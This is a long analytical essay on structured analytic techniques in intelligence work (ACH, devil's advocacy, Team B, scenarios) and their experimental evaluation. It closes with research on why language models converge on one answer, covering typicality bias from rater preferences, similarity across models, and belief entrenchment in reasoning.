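P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. For example, Mandel and colleagues asked analysts to judge which of four tribes in an invented region a man belongs to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, called its base rate, and how common various traits were in each tribe. The table uses two of the man's traits, being under 40 and speaking Zimban. The last column gives the ACH score for an analyst who rates a trait frequency of 90 per cent as highly consistent, 75 as consistent, 25 as inconsistent and 10 as highly inconsistent.

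| Tribe | Base rate | Share under 40 | Share speaking Zimban | Product | Probability | ACH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | .05 | .10 | .75 | .00375 | .012 | −2 |
| Bango | .20 | .10 | .25 | .00500 | .016 | −3 |
| Conda | .30 | .90 | .75 | .20250 | .648 | 0 |
| Dengo | .45 | .90 | .25 | .10125 | .324 | −1 |

The products add up to .3125, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities. Both methods rank Conda first and Dengo second, but Bayes' rule also shows that Conda is twice as likely as Dengo, which can't be learned from their ACH scores of 0 and −1. ACH ranks Acanda ahead of Bango, but Bayes' rule reverses their order because Bango is four times as large.

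Base rates can also change which group is most likely. If Conda made up 10 per cent of the population and Dengo 65 per cent, the same two traits would make Dengo more than twice as likely as Conda (.657 against .303). The ACH scores would stay the same, because the procedure does not account for base rates separately. An analyst could enter them as an item of evidence, since Heuer defined evidence broadly, but the eight steps include no instruction to do so.

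Critics also object that the instructions do not define "consistent". An analyst might take it to mean how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two match. These can differ a lot. In the tribe task, 90 per cent of the Dengo are under 40, but only 58 per cent of the people under 40 are Dengo. Heuer did suggest, as an optional refinement, that analysts could replace the pluses and minuses with the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true, which is the quantity Bayes' rule uses.

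The rating scale is also so coarse that small differences in how analysts use it can reverse a ranking. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and that three items count more heavily against B. All three give A a score of −5. One uses −2 readily and gives B −6, so A ranks higher. Another reserves −2 for extreme cases and gives B −3, so B ranks higher. The third uses −2 for two of the items and −1 for the other, so A and B tie. A reader who saw only the rankings would think the analysts disagreed about the evidence, when they differ only in how they use the scale.

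ACH also gives no guidance on evidence that is not independent. If two informants repeat what a third person told them, the second adds nothing, just as a follower's agreement adds nothing in Goldman's argument about experts. But a matrix gives each informant a row, so the same information counts twice. Bayes' rule can handle this, because once the first informant has reported, the probability that the second says the same thing is 1 under every hypothesis. The analyst still has to notice the connection, and one who multiplies the likelihoods of the two reports as if they were independent will also count the information twice.

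### What happened when people used it

American and British agencies recommended ACH for years before anyone tested it thoroughly. A US government handbook from 2009 said ACH had proved highly effective with large amounts of data but, according to Mandel and colleagues, cited no evidence for this.

The early tests were small. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment that was published in a journal in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. The researchers split 24 people across four conditions and gave them evidence in stages, with the early evidence favoring one hypothesis and the later evidence supporting a rival. They measured bias by whether people who were more confident in their first hypothesis also read later evidence as more favorable to it. ACH reduced this bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among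 experienced analysts, partly because the analysts showed less of it to begin with. It did not appear to make either group more willing to change hypotheses. With so few people in each condition, both the benefit for inexperienced people and the lack of one for analysts are uncertain.

*The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) tested nine three-person groups of students, all using a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs than in groups with mixed beliefs. This is evidence for using mixed groups, which Heuer recommended for his first step. It is not evidence for the matrix, because every group used ACH.

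Mandel and colleagues ran the first larger test with working analysts. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience, to two groups of 25. One group had just completed its agency's ACH training and had to use the technique on the tribe task. The other group received the training only after the experiment and could use any approach. The analysts knew the four base rates, 12 traits of the man, and how common each trait was in each tribe. Bayes' rule, with the traits treated as independent, gives probabilities of 46 per cent for Conda, 31 for Dengo, 15 for Bango and 8 for Acanda.

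The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the other group's by 21. Random numbers would have been off by 33. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that ACH made analysts less accurate, but it did not show the improvement that agencies expected. ACH is mainly designed to help analysts rank hypotheses, but it did not help with that either. On a scale where 1 is the correct order and 0 is no relation to it, the ACH group averaged .29 and the other group .24.

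The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent. They added up to 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the other.

ACH did make analysts much better at judging which traits were useful for identifying the tribe. Their ratings had a correlation of .68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with .17 in the other group. But within the ACH group, analysts who judged usefulness well were hardly more accurate than those who did not. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH directs attention to each item of evidence but leaves analysts with a poor rule for combining the items. They had not expected this result and said it should be replicated.

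The analysts' written work helps explain the results. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, coded it step by step and found that most of the trained analysts had departed from the procedure:

| What the analysts did | ACH group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 80% | 32% |
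| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 60% | 4% |
| Used base rates | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 64% | 100% (of 16) |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

Only 5 of the 25 ACH analysts relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as they had been trained to do, while 19 counted both consistent and inconsistent evidence. The experiment still tests ACH as trained analysts would use it in an agency, since these analysts had attended a half-day course and had the steps in front of them. Of the 25 analysts who did not take the course, 14 drew a matrix with hypotheses in the columns without being told to.

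Using base rates probably mattered most for accuracy, because the task made them unusually important. If the four tribes had been equally large, the same 12 traits would have made Acanda the most likely, at 36 per cent, with Conda at 33. An analyst who weighed every trait perfectly but ignored the base rates would therefore have chosen the tribe that was actually least likely. This makes the task hard for ACH, but the missing base rates would do less damage on questions where the hypotheses start out about equally likely.

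In 2016 Martha Whitesmith tested ACH on a different task, a disguised version of a real intelligence case. In results published in 2019, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor *serial position effects*, the tendency to give evidence more or less weight because of when it arrives.

In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) asked people playing the part of analysts to judge three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their probabilities became less coherent, breaking the rules of probability more, for example by adding up to more than 100 per cent. The probabilities were also no more accurate than a control group's. Participants tended to treat two perfectly correlated items as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious, which supports the critics' warning about double counting. A technique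 based on Bayes' rule also failed to improve accuracy, so replacing Heuer's scoring with the correct formula may not be enough if people still have to supply the judgments it uses.

The layout of the matrix may itself be a problem. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 161 students and university staff the same evidence in three formats. People who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than people who saw an ACH matrix or plain paragraphs. The researchers suggest that it is easier to read along a row and finish with one hypothesis before starting the next. They tested only the format and did not train anyone in ACH.

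In a second experiment, the same team tested whether 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets had the bias that ACH is meant to correct. About 66 per cent weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19 per cent relied only on supporting evidence, and 15 per cent relied only on contradicting evidence, as ACH requires. Nearly all of those who used both kinds changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only three of the nine who relied on contradicting evidence did. Nine people are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that the habit ACH teaches can make an analyst overlook how credible the evidence is.

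### The case for ACH

Some studies are more favorable. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) drew attention to a January 2000 paper by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, who compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that it had a significant advantage. Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed research on 12 structured techniques, drawing on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence that ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy work.

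When Coulthart repeated this conclusion in a 2017 article, Mandel and colleagues objected that the studies of ACH were small, often lacked a proper control group and rarely measured accuracy. Most of the larger experiments came too late for his review to include. Coulthart's dissertation also found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same. This supports the matrix more than the scoring rule, and it fits what the British analysts did when they ignored their instructions and counted evidence for a hypothesis as well as evidence against it.

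Defenders also object that the laboratory tasks are unrealistic. Real analysts almost never know that exactly 75 per cent of a group speaks a language, and nobody gives them a complete list of hypotheses. ACH may be most useful when the evidence is vague and plentiful. Mandel and colleagues replied that they saw no reason to expect a technique that fails on an easy problem to succeed on a harder one. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the tribe task fitted on a page, and a written record helps most when there is too much material to remember.

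Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tried to answer the objection with an experiment. They asked 227 Canadians with university degrees to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants. The claims carried NATO codes, in which a letter rates the informant's reliability and a number rates the claim's credibility. A1 means that the informant is completely reliable and the claim completely credible, while F3 means that the informant's reliability cannot be judged and the claim is possibly true.

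Before seeing the cases, the participants said what probability they attached to each term, so the researchers could apply Bayes' rule to each person's own numbers. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75 per cent, F3 to mean 55 per cent and A1 to mean 95 per cent. If the background check and the F3 informant point to a street artist and the A1 informant points to a gang member, that person should put the probability of a gang member at about 84 per cent.

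ACH did not improve performance on any of the measures. People in both groups gave the two answers probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent, and stayed much closer to 50–50 than their own estimates implied. The six cases included three matched pairs, in which the same evidence pointed to opposite answers. Within a pair, the ACH group's answers differed by 22 percentage points on average and the control group's by 18. The gap between the groups was just short of statistical significance. In the ACH ratings, evidence that a participant judged no better than a coin toss still had about 30 per cent of the influence of perfect evidence. The control group did not rate the evidence in this way, so people may also make this mistake without ACH.

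This experiment addresses the complaint about exact numbers, but its participants were not analysts, each case had only three items of evidence, and there was no correct answer to measure accuracy against. The 50 British analysts had more evidence, but all of it was precise and reliable. None of these experiments combined working analysts, a large and messy body of evidence, and a known answer. Still, the results point in the same direction across quite different tasks, and ACH seems unlikely to make individual judgments much more accurate.

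Few of the experiments tested whether ACH keeps alternatives open. Most gave people the hypotheses, so they could not show whether the first step helps analysts think of more. Dhami and colleagues cite two small studies, with 27 junior engineers in total, in which ACH users did not consistently come up with more hypotheses than people using two other techniques. They also note that there is little evidence for or against Heuer's claim that a matrix helps colleagues find the source of a disagreement. For someone who wants to report a disagreement, that claim matters more than whether the final ranking is right.

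### Averaging the judgments

Mandel and colleagues improved the British analysts' accuracy by correcting their answers afterwards. They first made each analyst's probabilities add up to 100 per cent while changing them as little as possible. If an analyst gave the four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, a total of 120, they subtracted 5 points from each to get 15, 25, 35 and 25. This correction cut the average error across analysts from 23 percentage points to 15. They then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 9 points, 61 per cent below the original.

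Adding a second analyst clearly helped, and so did adding a third, but a fourth or fifth brought no significant further gain. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not help.

Averaging works because people make errors in different directions. If one analyst gives Conda 70 per cent and another gives it 20, the average is 45, close to the correct 46, although both were far off. But the 61 per cent fall in error overstates the analysts' skill. When the researchers applied the same two corrections to random numbers, the error fell by about as much. The average of many random answers approaches 25 per cent for each tribe, and that answer is off by only 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst's error even after the first correction. The ranking is better evidence for combining judgments, because averaging over larger groups steadily brought the analysts'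 order of the tribes closer to the correct one but did not do so for random numbers.

Agencies seldom combine judgments this way. More often, colleagues and a director review one analyst's draft. Mandel and colleagues point to a classified American prediction market in which analysts' pooled forecasts appeared substantially more accurate than conventional reports. However, Karvetski and Mandel later cited a reply arguing that it was too soon to tell.

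Averaging also hides the disagreement, as giving President Obama a single probability for bin Laden's whereabouts would have done. This hardly matters in the tribe task, because everyone had the same complete information and the differences between analysts were mostly mistakes. But experts on an unsettled question may differ because they trust different sources or start from different assumptions, and to learn this a reader would need to see both sides and their reasons.

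## Devil's advocates, rival teams and other structured techniques

Analysts who use ACH weigh all the hypotheses themselves and end with one matrix. In several other structured techniques, someone has the job of arguing against the prevailing view, or analysts write out each alternative in full. These techniques might work better than ACH for reporting a disagreement, because they give readers arguments instead of scores. Researchers have tested them on working analysts even less than they have tested ACH.

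### What analysts do

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down their current judgment and list everything that must be true for it to hold. For each assumption, they ask what evidence supports it, whether it was once true but no longer is, and what would follow if it were false. The aim is to catch premises so familiar that nobody states them. In October 2002, police hunting a sniper around Washington looked for a white van because witnesses had reported one, but the two killers drove a blue Chevrolet. A check might have shown the police how much of their search depended on a few reports, though it could not have identified the right car.

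*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes a CIA paper built on such a check. The CIA paper's appendix, which is close to a list of cruxes, went through four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each one, the analysts gave their confidence, noted who dissented, and said how much the conclusion depended on it.

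Devil's advocacy is named after the Catholic official who argued against making a candidate a saint. One analyst, who may privately agree with the majority, picks the assumptions that look weakest, searches the evidence for gaps or possible deception, and builds the best case for another explanation. It is meant to counter groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves to preserve a consensus. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, surprising the Israelis and most American analysts. William Colby, then head of the CIA, afterward wanted to make devil's advocate an official role. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, an article in a CIA journal, describes how the initiative failed.

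Analysts use a Team A/Team B exercise when they already disagree about something basic. Each team reviews the same evidence and writes the strongest case for its own view. The teams then debate in front of colleagues, or print their cases side by side. The exercise is supposed to prevent the vague compromise wording that line-by-line negotiation can produce.

A red cell is a small group that writes speculative papers, often from an adversary's point of view. The CIA set one up just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some of its veterans reflected on the experience in The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026). To write as a foreign leader, analysts list the questions that leader would ask, answer them from what they know of the country's politics and history, and draft the memo or order that might result. They do this to avoid mirror-imaging, the assumption that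 foreign leaders will act as one's own leaders would. The method can mislead readers if the writers don't label the result as speculative. Artner and colleagues found one paper with scenarios told from a foreign government's viewpoint, and could not tell whether that government was considering them or American analysts had imagined them.

To develop scenarios, analysts brainstorm about the forces that could shape an outcome and often choose the two that seem most important and uncertain. They combine two possibilities for each force in a table with four cells. If the forces are oil prices and the unity of the army, for example, one cell is a future with high prices and a divided army. The analysts write a short account of each future and list events that would show which one is coming about. Scenarios are meant to stop analysts from forecasting that current trends will simply continue.

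### Team B and Soviet forces

The best-known rival team worked in 1976, when the United States was trying to judge why the Soviet Union was building so many nuclear missiles. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders who reviewed the agencies' work, thought National Intelligence Estimates had underrated the buildup. In August 1975 it asked President Ford for a "competitive analysis". Colby persuaded the board to first examine an estimate already under way. The board found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

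The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) reports that three B teams received the same data as the agencies' analysts. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* lists their subjects as the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet air defenses, and Soviet objectives. "Team A" was the group of analysts already working on that year's estimate, who held a wide range of views. The two sides wrote separately and then met for three formal confrontations.

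On the technical questions, the committee found that there was give-and-take and that the outsiders contributed constructively. The debate about objectives went worse. The historian Richard Pipes chaired the B team on objectives, and the agencies sent fairly junior specialists to argue with its prominent members. The team had been asked for alternatives to parts of the new estimate, but it spent much of its effort attacking old ones. One-sided details then leaked to the press.

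Pipes's team argued that the agencies were mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. American strategy relied on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. The team held that Soviet leaders rejected this idea and were building forces to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. Estimates that measured Soviet forces by American doctrine would therefore miss what those forces were for.

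The Senate committee complained mainly that everyone on the objectives team held similar views, which made its conclusion "predetermined". Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He added that the agencies could already dissent from any estimate, and that Team B had intimidated people with more balanced views. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the board wanted to know why earlier estimates had been misleading, so choosing people who had disagreed with those estimates made sense.

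Moynihan's argument works for testing an estimate but not for showing readers how expert opinion divides, because a team chosen for its views reveals nothing about how many experts share them.

Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, wrote that he had chosen the members himself, with the CIA director's approval, and had never met anyone on the advisory board beforehand, but the committee wrote that board members had been actively involved in choosing them. Pipes also objected that a recently retired CIA employee had drafted the committee's report, and that Team A had therefore essentially run the inquiry.

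The committee declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop reasonably objected that nobody can rate the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. He also listed real failures. By his account, the agencies had said that the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles and then, when the Soviets did, that they would not go far beyond it.

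Pipes claimed that Team B had a large effect. He wrote that CIA analysts stopped mirror-imaging in the following years, and that officials who had shared Team B's doubts but could express them only in footnotes now prevailed. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), which introduces extracts from the Team B report, also credits it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. But the committee rejected a newspaper's claim that the team had completely reversed the 1976 estimate, and Pipes thought such doubts had been spreading before 1976. Even if Team B did change the estimates, it may not have improved them.

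Later evidence mostly counts against Team B. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, concluded in a review for the CIA, *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, that nearly all of the team's criticisms had proved wrong. The team's report had also supported the fear that the Soviets were seeking the ability to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) argued that this ability would probably have brought no political gain because the result of such an attack was so uncertain. The historian Derek Leebaert disagrees with the critics of Team B. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes his view that Russian sources show the team to have been "fundamentally correct on all the key issues", despite some mistakes.

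Interviews with former Soviet officials, summarized by History News Network, indicate that the defense industry, not the military command, drove much of the buildup, and that this led American analysts to exaggerate how aggressive Soviet intentions were. A debate over which strategy explains the missiles can easily miss the possibility that strategy was not the main cause. But the interviews also suggest that American officials underrated the chance that the Soviets would strike first in a crisis, which is closer to Team B's position. Team B was chosen to correct the agencies, which had probably erred during the 1960s, but it seems to have erred in the opposite direction.

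### Sincere and assigned dissent

Team B's members at least believed what they argued. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether that matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment of hers in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. Each learned that two other people also favored a low award. In some groups a third person argued for a high one, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. This person's arguments were the same either way, and the researchers had programmed all the other members' contributions. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted them and noted which were original.

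Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier, similar study, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view, while a sincere dissenter prompted more thinking in new directions. Their own experiment compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whom participants knew to privately agree with the assigned position, one whom they knew to disagree with it, and one whose private view they did not know. The sincere dissenter produced better results than all three, measured by the number and quality of the solutions participants came up with.

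The advocate who agreed with the assigned position was still less effective than an ordinary dissenter, even though everyone knew about the agreement. Belief alone therefore does not seem to be enough, and the assignment itself may lead listeners to discount what they hear. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that it is hard to argue with someone who is only pretending, and that a sincere dissenter can free others to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong.

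Devil's advocates did better in other research, including the studies in Coulthart's review. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate a plan and a counterplan. These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, since an assigned critic may be better than no critic but worse than a colleague who really disagrees.

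### What scenarios do to forecasts

In a 2005 book, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, reported two experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. He argued that a detailed story makes its outcome seem more likely. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a government will fall within five years at 20 per cent. The analyst then writes separate scenarios for a coup, a debt crisis and a fight over the succession, and gives them 15, 15 and 10 per cent. The total is now 40 per cent, although the analyst has no new evidence.

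Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a standard handbook of structured techniques, replied that agencies use scenarios to prepare officials for several futures, not to predict one. This is a fair answer when the writers attach no probabilities to the scenarios. But experts disagree about whether they should, and some CIA papers do name a most likely outcome. Leaving probabilities out can also mislead readers, who may assume that four scenarios of equal length are equally likely.

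### What RAND found in finished reports

Artner and colleagues reviewed 63 finished intelligence products and found that 18 of them used a structured technique.

| Sample | Products | Used a technique | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), assumptions check, Team A/Team B, indicators |
| National Intelligence Council, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Scenarios (2), "what if" exercise, indicators |
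| Defense Intelligence Agency and CIA, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |

None of the 18 was a devil's advocate paper. Some analysts may have used structured techniques without mentioning them, but the reviewers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, because nearly all of them explained their research design.

The papers that used a technique considered a wider range of outcomes. Most of the others gave a consensus view, left its assumptions unstated, and expected current trends to continue. The techniques may not have caused this difference, because every paper that used one dealt mainly with an uncertain future, and analysts may turn to scenarios when they already see several possibilities. The reviewers judged quality themselves and did not check accuracy. Their interviews in 2014 indicated that no agency routinely measured how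 the techniques affected its analysis.

Two of the papers show how a technique can produce alternatives without reporting a disagreement. In the Team A/Team B paper, the CIA developed two hypotheses about a country's political future but did not say whether its analysts disagreed. If they did, readers could not tell which view had more support or which specialists held each one. In one National Intelligence Council product, the writers had only low to moderate confidence in their main judgment, but the scenarios they added in a box did not directly contradict it.

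### Overcorrection and noise

Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mandel, made two general criticisms of these techniques in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2017). One is that most biases have an opposite, but the techniques push in only one direction. For example, analysts who are right 80 per cent of the time when they say they are 70 per cent confident are underconfident. A warning against overconfidence might lead them to say 60 per cent, which doubles the error. This worry is realistic, because Mandel and Alan Barnes found that Canadian analysts were underconfident in a study of more than 2,000 strategic forecasts. A rule that every report must include an alternative could overcorrect in the same way, by placing a view with almost no support beside one with a lot.

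The other criticism concerns noise, meaning random variation between people's judgments or in one person's judgments over time. Splitting a problem into steps creates more judgments, and each can vary. If two analysts have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing at each of five independent steps, they will agree on all five only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). But random errors can cancel when people combine many small judgments, as happened when researchers averaged the British analysts' answers. Chang and colleagues suspected that splitting problems usually makes judgments less reliable, but noted that nobody had tested this.

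An experiment compared TRACE, a web-based technique that lets users move flexibly between parts of the process, with a typical technique that has a fixed order of steps, and with unaided reasoning. Participants who used TRACE produced higher-quality reasoning than either of the other groups. They were Americans with university degrees, recruited online, so working analysts might respond differently. Better reasoning also doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers.

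### The practitioners' reply

Practitioners answer that accuracy is only one purpose of these techniques. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that their main value is to make reasoning transparent and defensible, even if they improve accuracy only modestly. Colleagues can review a written record, compare it with later events and learn from mistakes. Heuer and Pherson also stressed collaboration. Defenders object that most experiments tested people working alone, while agencies use the techniques in groups.

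This reply has some force, especially for someone who wants to report a disagreement, because a record of where colleagues disagree is useful even if nobody's forecast improves. But the claim of transparency needs testing too. Artner and colleagues found that most of the scenario papers in one of their samples did not explain how the analysts had developed the scenarios or whom they had consulted. In a 2010 email about ACH, Heuer wrote that he would be inclined to ignore a test and trust common sense unless the test copied agency practice exactly. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, propose linking structured techniques more closely to forecasting methods.

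### Whose dissent, and what it can change

An agency can look for a sincere dissenter among its staff, but a language model told to argue for a position is at best like an assigned devil's advocate. Users who know about the instruction may discount the argument. Reporting what named experts who hold the view have written may avoid part of this problem. Nemeth's experiments involved exchanges between group members, so it is unclear how far their results apply to someone reading a summary.

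The dissent must also be able to affect the rest of the report. INR's nuclear dissent in 2002 was sincere, but it left the headline judgment of the Iraq estimate unchanged. The technical B teams of 1976 had more influence because they met the writers of the Soviet estimate while it was still a draft. An editor can check for this by deleting the dissenting passage and seeing whether any other sentence, particularly the headline judgment or its stated confidence, would have to change.

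## Why language models settle on one answer

Premature convergence means settling on one answer before the evidence justifies dropping the others. Analysts use structured techniques to guard against it. Language models are prone to it too, partly because of how developers train them and the tasks and texts users give them.

A one-sided answer does not show what else the model could have written. Suppose a model writes that COVID-19 probably came from an infected animal. It may assign almost all its probability to answers that say so. Or it may assign 60 per cent to a natural origin and 40 per cent to a laboratory one, but write out only the likelier. The difference matters because rewording the question can bring out the laboratory hypothesis only in the second case.

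### Raters prefer familiar text

Developers often take a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it further on people's ratings. They first train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this training narrows the range of answers because raters prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to believe statements that are easy to read. Zhang and colleagues model a rating as

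r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_base(y | x) + ε(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r_true is how good the answer really is, and ε is noise. The term π_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives to the answer, which measures how typical the answer is. If α is above zero, raters reward typical text even when it is no better.

To estimate α, the researchers used a dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, so correctness could not explain why people found one answer more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Some of this effect may reflect real merit, since a more typical answer can also be clearer.

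Training then amplifies the preference. If β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model, the best attainable model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_base(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so training raises each base probability to the power γ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the base model gives three equally good answers 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and γ is 3. The cubes are .125, .027 and .008, which rescale to 78, 17 and 5 per cent. Training has made the least typical answer a quarter as likely, even though it is as good as the others.

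The formula applies to whole answers, so typicality bias does not always favor a one-sided answer. If the familiar way to answer a contested question is to describe both camps, it favors that description. The bias is more likely to harm positions that few texts mention, even if serious specialists hold them. Zhang and colleagues ran most of their diversity tests on tasks such as jokes, stories and poems, so applying their findings to expert opinion is an inference. They also cite other researchers who attribute the narrowing to the training algorithms. Their result shows that ratings can cause narrowing, but not how much of it they cause.

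Greater capability alone will not remove this bias from newer models, because it comes from people's ratings. Developers also train models on tasks whose results a program can check, so that training does not depend on raters' preferences. But no program can check the answer to a question that experts have not settled.

### Similar answers from different models

The narrowing matters more because different models often give similar answers, as Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found when they tested more than 70 models in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave every model 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They then converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to the same request exceeded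 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

Jiang and colleagues describe two visible clusters in the models' metaphors about time, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a proper comparison. Two responses to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they score high even when their ideas differ. Among pairs expressing different ideas, the critics found a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remained. Neither team collected human responses to the same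 prompts, so it is unclear whether people's responses would have been much more varied.

The critics also checked the two clusters by having a language model label what each response compared time to. In the original researchers' data, 90.2 per cent of responses compared time to a river and only 3.3 per cent to weaving, with the rest spread across many other comparisons. This makes the concentration on a single answer look stronger, but it also shows that alternatives sometimes appear without special prompting.

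Newer models may show this slightly less. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses from 15 more recent models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5 per cent used a river. But they worded the prompt slightly differently, and the earlier figure comes from a different kind of model, one that anyone can download. Some of the newer models also offered several metaphors, which is roughly what a reader would want on an open question. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, 85.1 per cent used a river.

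If models do converge, asking a second one adds less evidence than it seems to. Goldman made the same point about followers who agree with whatever an expert believes, since their agreement is no further evidence that the expert is right.

### Reasoning that favors the first guess

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This can help them find a mistake, but they can also use it to build a case for whatever they wrote first. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures this tendency, which it calls belief entrenchment, using a rule from probability theory: a rational reasoner's next change of belief should not be predictable from its current belief.

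For example, suppose someone thinks a hypothesis is 60 per cent likely and is about to see a test result. The test comes out positive half the time if the hypothesis is true and a quarter of the time if it is false, so the chance of a positive result is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 40 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a positive result would raise the person's estimate to 75 per cent and a negative one would lower it to 50. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 50 = 60 per cent, which is the same as the starting estimate. A person who expects the test to raise their estimate on average should therefore already have a higher one.

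He and colleagues tested for violations by fitting a straight line to many questions:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be about zero for a rational reasoner. If M is 0.10 and one model starts at 80 per cent while another starts at 30 per cent, the gap between them widens by 5 percentage points on average.

The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model rated how strongly each reasoning step supported an answer. When a model reasoned alone, the entrenchment score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. The average score per reasoning step was .037 for forecasts, .086 for papers and .103 for opinions, so entrenchment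 was worst for opinions, which no later event could prove right or wrong. Instructions to think critically made little difference overall.

On the forecasting questions, higher scores went with less accurate predictions. This is evidence against a harmless explanation, in which models start out too cautious and improve their answers by moving away from 50 per cent. Random errors by the rating model would not explain the positive scores either, because they tend to push the score down. If that model rates a starting belief too high by chance, the next change tends to look too low.

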